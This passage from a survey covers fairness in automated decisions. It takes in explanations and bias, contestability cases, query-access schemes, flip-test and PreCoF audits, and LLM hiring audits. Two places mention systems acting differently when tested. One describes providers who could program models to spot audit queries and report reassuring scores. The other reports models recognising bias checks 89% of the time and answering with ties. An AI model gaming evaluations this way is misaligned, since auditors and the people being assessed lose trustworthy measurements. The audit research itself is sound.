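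A biased model may use a proxy for a trait such as gender, and then even an accurate explanation contains no obvious warning sign. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared bias based directly on gender with bias through a proxy. Its 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that favoured men. The model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men they saw and 40% of the women. For some participants, the profiles and the model included the applicant's gender. For others, they included the applicant's university instead, and the model marked down women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.

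The charts helped people recognise the bias when it came from gender but not when it came from the university. In both cases, people who saw charts approved fewer women than people who did not. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Some participants wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college, although the chart was their only evidence for this.

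Before a second round, participants learned that the model had favoured men, and some also saw which universities were associated with women. Among participants who had charts and saw a university in the profile, these disclosures made both their judgement of the model and their own decisions fairer, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. One participant was unmoved and wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". People who had both charts and disclosures did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither, so the disclosures had roughly offset the harm from the charts.

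Other experiments suggest that better designs might help. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested four kinds of explanation on more than 160 people and found that different kinds exposed different problems, such as a whole model being unfair or a model treating two similar people differently. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an improvement when people making parole decisions saw a measure of the AI system's bias next to its recommendation. That experiment had only 48 participants, and its bias figures came from a random number generator. It therefore tested how people respond to such figures, not whether a provider can supply accurate ones.

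*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) looks at research on AI advice more generally and also finds that explanations can make people more confident and make the AI seem more useful without improving their decisions.

### Whether quality measures predict any of this

Developers could skip many of these experiments if computed measures predicted how people would fare. The ratings collected by Liedeker and colleagues showed that individual measures are poor guides even to people's opinions. The researchers also trained five kinds of statistical model to predict the ratings, using each of the 127 possible combinations of their seven measures. Most of the resulting models did worse than guessing the average rating every time.

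In the example described most fully, the best combination used three measures and accounted for 33% of the variation in satisfaction with explanations about heart disease. Adding more measures made the predictions worse. The 33% figure is probably an overestimate, because it is the best of many attempts on only 25 explanations. Prediction was difficult partly because the raters often disagreed, so there may be no single standard of quality for a formula to match. The raters also only said whether an explanation was understandable, and nobody checked whether they had understood it.

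*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* comes closer to measuring action. In its interviews, 43 people repeatedly chose which of two ways of getting a loan they would be more willing to carry out. One option was closer to the applicant's data by ordinary distance, and the other was closer when the researchers weighted the features by rankings from a pilot study. In that pilot, common measures had matched people's preferences badly. Such weights may improve predictions of what people choose, but choosing an option in an interview is much easier than carrying it out.

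The internship experiments test this more directly. Their counterfactuals were valid, realistic and as close as possible to the student's CV, so they would have scored well on the usual measures. Yet the same advice led to success in 2.00 semesters with one timetable and 2.90 with the other. No measure calculated from the CV and the model could have predicted this difference, because neither included the timetable.

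### Measuring the protective effect

A test of the protective effect would have to follow everyone who receives a refusal, because counting only the people who succeed can mislead. Ignoring how long success takes can also mislead, since some people have a deadline, such as a student who will lose her home after two semesters. In the first internship experiment, acceptance rates were nearly equal for counterfactuals and reason codes. But multiplying those rates by the share of quick plans suggests that, when the timetable clashed, roughly 8% of all plans made with counterfactuals succeeded within two semesters, compared with about 40% of those made with reason codes.

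The test also needs comparison groups. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compares people who receive useful explanations with people who receive none and with people who receive placebos, which sound like explanations but contain no information. In a lending experiment, a placebo might read, "Your application did not meet our model's criteria." Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which people trusted a system about as much after placebos as after real explanations. With a placebo group, researchers can check whether people who receive real explanations do better than those who receive placebos or only feel better treated.

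To measure whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers could put errors into some applicants' records and bias into some of the models, then count justified and mistaken challenges separately. If an explanation makes everyone suspicious, people will catch more errors, but they will also dispute more correct decisions. For recourse, researchers would record the time and money people spent, including on failed attempts, and whether those who got a loan could afford to repay it.

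None of the experiments described here followed real loan or job applicants. Most participants were paid online volunteers who spent a few minutes on an invented case, so the results provide little evidence about what people do over months with their own money at stake.

A lender could run a better test by randomly assigning different letters to refused applicants. Where the law requires an explanation, the lender could not send anyone a placebo, but it could compare lawful alternatives, such as reason codes alone and reason codes with one or two counterfactuals. Suppose 20% of refused applicants normally obtain a loan within two years, and the lender wants to know whether a new letter raises this to 25%. By the usual calculation, it would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large lender refuses that many people quickly. Its own records show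 only the applicants who come back, so it would have to contact the others to find out whether they had given up, borrowed elsewhere on worse terms or spent a year following advice that did not suit them.

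## Giving people grounds to contest a decision

An applicant whom a bank refused by mistake needs the bank to review its decision, not advice on how to succeed next time. To get that review, she needs evidence that something went wrong. Huang and Grote examine whether counterfactual explanations can provide this evidence. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding the revocation of a decision. Revocation here includes a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure.

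### A complaint about one past decision

Huang and Grote distinguish contestation from both recourse and justification. Justification concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. A bank justifies its model by showing that it is reliable and fair across all applicants. Experts do this work, and the bank and its developers bear the burden of proof. But even if the model is right about 95% of applicants, someone who believes she is among the other 5% still has a complaint.

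Unlike recourse, contestation sets the applicant's interests against the provider's. If she proves her case, the provider may lose its customers' trust or face legal claims. She bears the burden of proof, although the provider holds the model and the records.

Justification and contestation overlap more than this suggests. One of Huang and Grote's examples of a badly justified model is a system that graded students partly by their school's past results. A student who learned that she would have got a higher grade at another school could complain about her own grade, and the same complaint would apply equally to everyone else's.

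A loan applicant can get a decision reviewed by showing a serious possibility of error, but overturning it usually takes stronger evidence. Huang and Grote use the lower standard to judge whether an explanation gives someone grounds to contest a decision. They assume that no human took part in the decision. If a loan officer had the final say, the applicant would also have to find out what the officer did with the model's score.

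### What Kyle Behm would have had to prove

Counterfactual explanations seem most promising for contesting a decision as discriminatory, and Huang and Grote test this use on a real case. In 2012 Kyle Behm, an engineering student in Georgia, applied online for hourly jobs at seven American companies, all of which rejected him. According to *Are workplace personality tests fair?* (Weber and Dwoskin, 2014), he had done similar work before and had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier. An employee of the supermarket chain Kroger told him that he had scored "red" on its personality test, a sign that he might ignore customers when upset or angry.

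Huang and Grote describe a lawsuit, but the 2014 reports describe complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* reports that Behm's father filed the complaints on his son's behalf.

The applicant would have had trouble blaming the personality test for his rejection unless a better score would have got him an interview. Even if this counterfactual was true, he still had to show that his disorder had lowered his score, and that the disorder had too little bearing on the job to justify rejecting him.

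The hiring model could not help him with the first of these, because it took the score as given. Changing "red" to "green" shows how the model uses the score, but not why he got it. He might have come closer by changing individual answers. The 2012 test had about 80 personality questions, asking how far applicants agreed with statements such as "You are always cheerful." If the answers that reflected his disorder had lost him the interview, he would have had a much stronger case, though probably still needed medical evidence.

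On the second point, he could offer references from earlier jobs, where he said his disorder had never been an issue. Another applicant with the same disorder and counterfactual but a poor work record might have failed here.

The law can lighten this burden. Christopher Kuczynski, an EEOC lawyer quoted by Weber and Dwoskin, said that if an impairment affects someone's test results and the employer excludes the person because of those results, the employer has to defend its use of the test. On that view, Behm would have had to connect his disorder to the rejection, and the employer would then have had to show why the test was appropriate for the job.

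People can contest some decisions without a counterfactual explanation. *Do You Often Have A Hard Time Getting Out Of Bed*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes an appeal ruling that treated a personality test as a medical examination under American disability law. The court reasoned that the test was designed partly to reveal mental illness and that it hurt the employment prospects of people with mental disabilities. An applicant could not discover these grounds by querying the hiring model, however many times they tried, because the grounds depend on what the test asks and its purpose.

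### Why one explanation cannot serve both purposes

A counterfactual for contesting a decision varies features the decision should not depend on, such as sex, ethnicity or age. People can seldom change these, whereas recourse requires features they can change, such as savings or qualifications. Because the two sets hardly overlap, a provider that sends only one explanation will usually serve one purpose and neglect the other.

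Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant called Kenji, who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. By the provider's measure, the extra year is the smallest change. They argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, because any measure of smallness is open to dispute. For this, they require that the feature be inadmissible and that the decision depend on it robustly enough to trigger a review. They do not say how robust the dependence must be, and employers would probably argue about it in close cases.

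Kenji's complaint is about his own rejection, so it doesn't establish that the model disadvantages his ethnic group as a whole. A model that treats groups equally on average may still have rejected him because of his ethnicity.

Checking one attribute at a time can miss discrimination. Suppose a hiring model has a pass mark of 100 and adds 3 points for being white and 3 for being a man. A Black woman who scores 95 would score 98 if only her race or only her sex were changed, so she would still be rejected. As a white man, she would have scored 101 and got an interview. Huang and Grote regard this last counterfactual as sufficient grounds for a complaint, even when changing either attribute alone would not reverse the decision.

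To rule out discrimination, somebody therefore has to check every combination of attributes. Each of k yes-or-no attributes can stay the same or change, which gives 2ᵏ possibilities. One of these changes nothing, so 2ᵏ − 1 remain to be checked. That is 3 for two attributes, 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. Attributes with more than two values add to the number. With two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands, there are 2 × 5 × 4 − 1 = 39 alternatives to the applicant's own combination.

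The task is easier if the provider reveals scores as well as decisions. The woman would see her score rise from 95 to 98 when she changed her race, and would not need to find the combination that took her past 100. In a model that simply adds points, one query per attribute would be enough. A more complex model might reward only the combination of being white and male, and she would have to test that combination to discover this.

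### Mistakes about one person

A model can also learn a pattern that is sound in general but wrong for a particular person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that his risk would not have been high if he had eaten meat or dairy products. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron.

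The explanation helps him because it shows which pattern the model applied, and he can answer that the pattern doesn't fit his case. To do so, he has to know how diet, iron and fatigue are connected, and what his own condition does. He also has to be lucky enough to receive the counterfactual about his diet rather than one about, say, exercise. People can use a counterfactual to spot this kind of error only if they already know the fact that the model lacks.

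Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. The recorded ratio is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error or old data. If the bank tells her that she would have got the mortgage with a ratio below 40%, and she knows that hers is 30%, she will notice the mistake. But the bank could instead tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, and she would start saving for one without noticing the mistake.

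It would be easier to show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct, but the bank would also have to show her the figures it calculated from her data. Otherwise, if the fault lies in the bank's formula for the ratio, her income and debts may be recorded correctly and she will find nothing to dispute.

### Evidence strong enough to reverse a decision

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should make a provider reverse its decision. They leave discrimination aside and look for decisions that are wrong by the provider's own standards, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

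Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of €30,000 and tells her that it would have accepted her with €30,100. She may feel that two such similar applicants should get the same decision. If she is right, the bank's model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be accepting the applicant with €30,100. Freiesleben and colleagues prove more generally that if the two should be treated alike and the counterfactual lies within a certain distance of her data, the model makes a wrong decision somewhere within that distance. Nearly every model makes such a mistake, so this gives the bank little reason to reverse her refusal. Sometimes similar applicants shouldn't be treated alike, as when one is 17 and the other is 18, and only the older one can legally sign a loan agreement.

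They identify three kinds of evidence that give people stronger grounds to contest a decision. The most straightforward is proof that the provider used wrong data and that its model would have decided differently with the right data. A bank that still refused the applicant given such proof would cast doubt on its own model.

Someone can also present relevant facts that were not among the model's inputs, such as Yaojun's thalassaemia. A student whose essay a detection program flags for cheating might show her drafts and the essay's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking more information into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the predictions are the best possible both with and without it. Real predictions are not that good, and a school will have no model that can weigh handwritten notes, so in practice a person has to judge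 such evidence.

The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a bank trains 20 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random seed, and all 20 perform well. For one applicant, 13 models output a refusal and 7 an acceptance. If her data warrant acceptance, 13 models are wrong, and if they warrant refusal, 7 are. A model picked at random from the 20 therefore has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her.

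This disagreement between models does not show that the refusal was wrong, and the bank could point out that most of them gave the same result. It seems a better reason for careful human review than for automatic reversal. It is still worth knowing about, because applicants cannot learn from an ordinary refusal letter that a different random seed might have led to a loan.

### Letting recipients choose the questions

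Huang and Grote propose letting recipients test a limited number of counterfactuals of their choice. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a better test score, and then whether his race had made a difference. This takes the choice away from providers, which might otherwise disclose only harmless explanations. It also lets people use what they know about their own lives. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access and argue that European data protection law may already require it. The judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* only partly supports this argument. The Court linked explanation to the right to contest and accepted information about how different data would have changed the result, but it did not give recipients the right to choose the data.

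Under the scheme detailed in *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), the recipient would have 30 days to request access and could then submit 50 altered versions of her application. The provider would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, the presumption would be in her favour. A reversed result would give her grounds for an appeal, in which the provider would have to justify the difference, but it would not automatically overturn the decision.

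In Stewart's example, a hiring program rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, and she tries four changes.

| Change to the application | Score (pass mark 0.60) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Graduation year 2011 instead of 1991 | 0.71 |
| "Michael Gordon" instead of "Maria Gonzalez" | 0.58 |
| "Extensive full-stack" instead of "25 years enterprise" experience | 0.64 |
| Newer programming technologies instead of older ones | 0.69 |

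The graduation year is her best evidence, since it reveals her approximate age and changing it raises her score well past the mark. The new name suggests both a different sex and a different ethnicity, so she can't tell which raised her score. The employer also has a fair answer to the last change, because experience with newer technologies may be a different skill. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes ought to make no difference, and would leave such disputes to an independent adjudicator.

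If a human made the final decision, the employer might say that the score played no part. Stewart replies that if the score did influence the decision, the employer must explain why the score depends on graduation year, and if it did not, the employer must explain why it uses the program. The second explanation would embarrass the employer but might not get Maria an interview.

Fifty queries are enough to check all 31 combinations of five yes-or-no attributes, but not all 63 combinations of six. Raising the limit would be risky, because with enough queries people can reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information from it. Huang and Grote suggest that recipients could start with their most plausible suspicions or spread their queries over different kinds of features. They doubt that most people could do this well alone. Behm, for example, knew about his disorder but might not have connected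 it with a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge to help, which would cost much more than generating a single automated sentence.

Applicants could misuse the queries, for example to work out how far to overstate their income. By halving the range with each query, an applicant would need about eight queries to find the lowest income that would have got her a loan, to the nearest €100 within a range of €20,000. Stewart argues that 50 queries reveal far too little to map a complicated model. That is probably right, but this applicant only needs to know her own cut-off. Groups could also pool their queries, so Stewart proposes limits across applications and checks for coordinated patterns. For fraud detection, only licensed representatives would have access. Huang and Grote add that well-off people are usually better placed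 to exploit such knowledge, so it could increase inequality.

Providers could also cheat by programming their systems to recognise test queries and give them reassuring scores while still discriminating against real applicants, much as some carmakers did in emissions tests. To counter this, Stewart proposes surprise tests by regulators, compulsory records of any difference between test and normal processing, and penalties.

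The people with the most to gain from testing a decision may also have the least time to do it. In the United States, trained testers check landlords for discrimination, and people looking for a home seldom do it themselves. Stewart proposes that providers run a standard set of tests on request and report the results in plain language, and that publicly funded services handle harder cases.

There is little evidence yet on whether such access would help. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions. Among the completed cases, people who had obtained some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people who had obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and in which of them people obtain evidence. One researcher classified all the cases and counted people in borderline cases as having partial access if they could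 make specific, testable claims. People with strong cases can usually do that, so the figures may partly measure how strong the cases were.

### Whether people have a right to an explanation

The queries and case workers cost money, and philosophers disagree about whether providers owe people this much. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that they do. People cannot avoid institutions such as employers and lenders, so they need to be able to plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected, which she calls informed self-advocacy. The two abilities depend on each other, because planning years ahead makes little sense if an uncorrected mistake could ruin the plan.

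Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that can be justified to everyone affected. One of her examples is a school system in Washington, D.C., that fired teachers partly because of their scores from a secret statistical model. The teachers could find nobody to explain the scores. She does not expect people to make sense of such systems alone, and wants experts to help them free of charge.

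Critics dispute each part of this argument. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want are difficult or even impossible to extract from automated systems. Grote himself argues, with Paulo, that laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret such explanations, and that independent institutions should check models for safety as they check medicines. Others see a double standard, since institutions rarely have to explain human decisions in such detail. Munch and Bjerring (2025) report in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem* a consensus in favour of a moral right to explanation, and ask whether language models could reduce the cost of honouring it.

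Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) disagree with that consensus in *No right to an explanation*. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right. Aisha's case fits their view because a copy of her record would protect her better than an explanation, but Yaojun's does not, because he needs to know that his diet mattered before he can object. Cases like his are hard to count because people who receive no explanation seldom discover that a decision was wrong.

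Individual rights in privacy law have long overburdened ordinary people. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) worry that a right to explanation could give people the illusion of a remedy. They call this the "transparency fallacy" and would give more attention to impact assessments and to agencies that act on people's behalf.

Some faults are invisible in a single case. In 2018, the EEOC announced an agreement with the electronics retailer Best Buy after a long investigation found that the company's personality tests had probably disadvantaged applicants by race and national origin (EEOC, 2018). A former commissioner had brought the charge. An applicant who knew only her own result could hardly have discovered the pattern. But the tests were given between 2003 and 2010, so the agreement came more than seven years after the last of those applicants took one.

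Individual complaints can also start or strengthen such investigations. The EEOC had been investigating Kroger's test since 2007 because of one woman's allegations, and it added Behm's complaint to its inquiry. Weber and Dwoskin report that by 2014 Kroger had cut the personality section from about 80 questions to 12 statements and removed many of the questions that had troubled Behm and his father. The company declined to comment on the changes.

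## Auditing for discrimination by changing a protected attribute

An auditor does not have to wait for someone to complain. If she can query the model and has a file of applications, she can change the recorded sex or ethnicity in each one, leave everything else as it was, and count how many decisions flip. She is looking for people for whom

f(x, a) ≠ f(x, a′)

where f now gives the decision, a is the person's recorded attribute, a′ is the alternative, and x is the rest of the data. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls the share of such people the "Unfairness Score".

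The direction of the flips matters as well as their number. In *PreCoF*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) ran this test on a model that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. For 45 non-white students, changing their ethnicity to white turned a predicted fail into a pass. The reverse happened for only 3 white students.

### A scorecard that passes the test

If a bank's model excludes ethnicity or gives it no weight, this test cannot detect discrimination. Suppose a scorecard awards 2 points for every €1,000 of income, 30 points for living in the north of the city, and nothing for sex or ethnicity. The pass mark is 100, so people in the north need an income of €35,000 and people in the south need €50,000.

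A majority and a minority ethnic group each send in 100 applications. Incomes are the same in both groups, but at every income level 90% of the majority live in the north and 90% of the minority live in the south.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €30,000 (refused in either district) | 20 | 20 |
| Earn €40,000, live in the north (accepted) | 54 | 6 |
| Earn €40,000, live in the south (refused) | 6 | 54 |
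| Earn €50,000 (accepted in either district) | 20 | 20 |
| **Total refused** | **26** | **74** |
| **Decisions that flip when the recorded ethnicity changes** | **0** | **0** |

The bank refuses almost three times as many minority applicants as majority applicants, although they earn just as much. Yet it can truthfully report that changing an applicant's ethnicity never changes its decision.

### Finding the proxy

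PreCoF, the method that gives the paper by Goethals and colleagues its name, looks for proxies by comparing the two groups' counterfactuals. It takes everyone the model refused and changes one feature at a time, trying a set of typical values for each. For feature j and group s, it calculates

CoF(j, s) = share of refused people in group s for whom changing j alone reverses the decision

PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, everyone else)

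On the scorecard, moving to the north would reverse 54 of the 74 minority refusals (73%) and 6 of the 26 majority refusals (23%), so postcode scores 50 percentage points. An income of €50,000 would reverse every refusal in both groups, so income scores zero, and the auditor knows to ask the bank about postcode.

A simple search for features that correlate with ethnicity could mislead an auditor, because the model may not use them. Goethals and colleagues illustrate this with ten invented pupils. Their hobbies predict their sex better than any other feature, but the model doesn't use hobbies. It fails most of the girls because of the school they attend, and PreCoF flags the school.

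They also tried the method on five real datasets. For each, they trained one model with the protected attribute, a second without it, and a third without either the attribute or the feature PreCoF had flagged. The last column gives the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions for each model, in that order.

| Dataset and attribute | Predictions that became favourable when the attribute changed | Feature flagged | Gap in percentage points |
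|---|---|---|---|
| American incomes, sex | 13 women, 1 man | Marital status | 17.0 / 17.1 / 16.8 |
| Young offenders in Catalonia, foreign or local | 7 foreigners, no locals | National group | 17.5 / 11.9 / 1.0 |
| School grades, sex | 3 boys, no girls | School | 4.3 / 11.5 / 6.6 |
| Bar exam, ethnicity | 45 non-white students, 3 white | Entrance exam score | 15.9 / 14.3 / 7.5 |
| Violent crime by community, Black or not | None | Share of children born to unmarried parents | 4.5 / 3.5 / 3.5 |

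In the school data, the two tests gave opposite results. Flipping students' sex showed a small bias against boys, while comparing features showed that girls were disadvantaged because more of them attended the school with lower grades. The model gave girls fewer favourable predictions, although their real grades were higher on average. Removing sex from the data widened the gap from 4.3 to 11.5 points, because the model could no longer take girls' better results into account.

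Removing the flagged feature nearly closed the gap in Catalonia but did little to reduce it in the income data, where another feature still recorded whether someone was a husband. Goethals and colleagues want lawyers and policymakers to decide whether a feature such as an entrance exam score justifies the difference it causes. They do not recommend removing every feature that PreCoF flags.

The method changes one feature at a time, so it can miss proxies that work only in combination. It can also miss a proxy when one group's unfavourable predictions are further from the decision boundary, because a single change is then less often enough to reverse them. In a dataset on reoffending, every feature appeared more often in the counterfactuals of people who were not African American, because their unfavourable predictions were closer to the boundary. The method also needs enough refusals in each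 group to compare, and the auditor must know each person's sex or ethnicity, even if the model does not use it as an input.

### Counterfactual fairness

The flip test is easy to confuse with counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) defined in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Under their definition, a decision is fair if it would have been the same in a world where the person belonged to a different demographic group. Her other features might also differ in that world. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe this as changing the attribute "in a causally consistent way". Some descriptions miss this distinction, including the one in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, which holds the other attributes constant.

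The formal condition is

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

for every outcome y and every alternative a′. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if her attribute had been a′ and everything that depends on it had changed accordingly. To calculate it, the auditor needs a causal model. She uses the person's real data to infer the background factors that ethnicity does not affect, changes the ethnicity, and works out the remaining features again.

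In the scorecard example, suppose that ethnicity affects only where people live, perhaps because landlords discriminate. Let u, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, stand for all the other influences on a person's address. Members of the majority live in the north if u is below 0.9, and members of the minority if u is below 0.1. A minority applicant who lives in the south must have a u of at least 0.1. If she had belonged to the majority, she would have lived in the north if her u was below 0.9. Given that her u is at least 0.1, the probability of this is 0.8 / 0.9, or 8/9.

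The model therefore predicts that 48 of the 54 minority applicants who earn €40,000 and live in the south would have got the loan if they had belonged to the majority, but the flip test found no such applicants.

The flip test can also change more decisions than the causal model does. Suppose the bank gives 30 extra points to minority applicants in the south to offset the effect of postcode. Changing only the recorded ethnicity now reverses 60 decisions, since the 54 minority applicants would lose their loans and the 6 majority applicants on the same income in the south would gain them. Under the causal model only 12 decisions would change, because most of the 54 would have lived in the north and passed anyway. A bank that reduced the disadvantage in this way would do much worse on the flip test, and might also break a law against treating people differently by ethnicity.

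The audit's result depends on the causal model, which the data cannot fully confirm. Suppose the minority's families arrived when the south was the only district with new housing, and that this alone explains the pattern. A second auditor might then reason that an applicant with the same family history but a different ethnicity would still live in the south, and she would find no unfair decisions where the first auditor found 48.

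FlipTest, a method that Goethals and colleagues describe, avoids the need for a causal model by pairing each member of one group with a similar member of the other, minimizing the total difference across all pairs. On the original scorecard, it would pair 48 refused minority applicants with accepted majority applicants who have the same income. However, it needs a measure of similarity, which people can dispute in the same way as the distance measures used for counterfactual explanations.

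Researchers also disagree about what the causal definition adds. In the first causal model, the minority's refusals would fall from 74 to 26, the same as the majority's. Demographic parity, a simpler standard, also requires equal rates for all groups, but without any causal reasoning. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two standards are much the same, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects this.

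### Whether race can vary while all else stays fixed

The disagreement between the two auditors is partly about what ethnicity is. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that counterfactuals about race may rest on an incoherent idea of race. In their example, Nora is told that a university would have admitted her if she had not been Latina. To judge whether this is true, we have to imagine a Nora who is not Latina but is otherwise the same person.

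Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of race. If races don't exist, as sceptics hold, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, it consists partly in a history of unequal power and in how institutions treat people, and nobody can change that for Nora while leaving the rest of her life as it was. Treating race as a separate, changeable trait fits best with the view that race is a biological attribute, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

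They also object that the truth of a counterfactual depends on which imaginary worlds count as similar to ours, and that people with different experiences will reasonably choose different worlds. A causal model doesn't remove this choice, since somebody decides what its variables and arrows represent.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a related argument about causal diagrams, which assume that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could change without disturbing the others. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of men but 35% of women got in. The overall gap arose because more women applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A standard diagram treats sex and choice of department as separate things, with sex influencing the choice.

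Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people regard mathematics as a male subject. They compare this to Catholicism. Belief in the Pope's authority is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than an effect of being Catholic, so one can't remove it and then measure the effect of Catholicism alone. On this view, the second auditor's mistake may have been to treat a family's history of arrival and settlement as separate from its ethnicity.

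Kasirzadeh and Smart set out ten points on which designers should state and justify their assumptions before using counterfactuals of this kind, but they don't propose a ban. Designers should say what they take race to be, why they prefer that view, and whom they consulted. They should say whether they rely on similar worlds or on a causal model, and check whether the other approach gives a different answer. They should also define similarity for the case at hand and justify keeping everything but race the same. They should consider what is lost when race is treated as a variable, how race works in the setting they study, and whether their view of race could hinder efforts against injustice.

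These points would require both auditors to publish their assumptions about family history, which explain why one found 48 unfair decisions and the other found none. Readers could then judge those assumptions, although the points would not settle which auditor was right.

### What the flip test can do without a theory of race

An auditor who uses only the flip test has a good reply to this objection. She is checking whether the model's output changes when she replaces the value "Latina" in an input field, not asking what Nora's life would have been like. The result is a fact about the software, and it holds regardless of what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant something similar, since they find it easy to imagine telling a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects the Pope's infallibility, and then watching what the decision-maker does.

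Kusner and colleagues made a version of this reply, suggesting that experiments could vary how others perceive a person's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed perception of race either. Their answer is a strong objection to experiments on human perception, but it is weak when an auditor edits a recorded field, because she can see exactly what she changed.

However, the reply establishes only that the model uses the field. To call this discrimination, the auditor still needs to know what the field records about people and why using it is wrong. The reply also doesn't support counterfactual fairness, which depends on what the person's life would have been like with a different protected attribute, and it doesn't help with proxies. On the scorecard, the auditor could show that the postcode field changes decisions, but to object to this as ethnic discrimination, she has to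 argue that address and ethnicity are bound together in this city. She needs history and sociology to argue this, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account would help her.

The reply also weakens when the application has no field for ethnicity and the auditor has to suggest it by other means.

### Swapping names in applications to language models

Language models can read whole CVs, and auditors usually test them by changing the applicant's name. Economists developed this method to test human employers, sending them matching applications under names that suggested different ethnic groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from counterfactual fairness. They point out that a name also suggests social class and familiarity, so a name swap measures the response to everything the name suggests.

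*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest of the recent hiring audits, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of identical profiles, one with a typically Black name and the other with a typically White name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to inviting the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points found in a large experiment with human employers. The models from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of them also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Because GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, the audit is weak evidence about older models in general.

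The gap can be small even when many decisions flip. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had the 3.01-point gap, changing the name flipped the decision in 3,643 pairs (15%). The gap implies that about 2,180 of these flips favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one. Some may have nothing to do with race, since a model can react to any change in its text. An auditor can check this by swapping names within the same racial group and counting the flips again.

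Auditors can get this comparison wrong. Morla and colleagues tested names from six groups and at first compared the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups with the difference between two runs on the same input. The range of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times the range of two, so even a model that ignored names would have seemed biased. After they corrected this error, only a small effect in hiring remained, in which White men's names scored lowest.

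Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. They also planted artificial biases to check the method. It reliably detected the larger biases, but not those as small as the ones in dispute. The order of candidates in a list mattered about as much as any demographic difference.

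When the models had to rank identical applications under different names, they always declared a tie. When asked what the request was for, they identified it as a check for fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also declared a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But an auditor can't learn anything from the ties, so Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on candidates with different qualifications and rotated the names among them.

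### How the prompt and the cues change the result

These audits used short, simple prompts, but employers may use more detailed ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with prompts that warned models against bias, and found almost none. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates, despite the warnings. The newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested might do better with realistic prompts, but they were tested only with simple ones.

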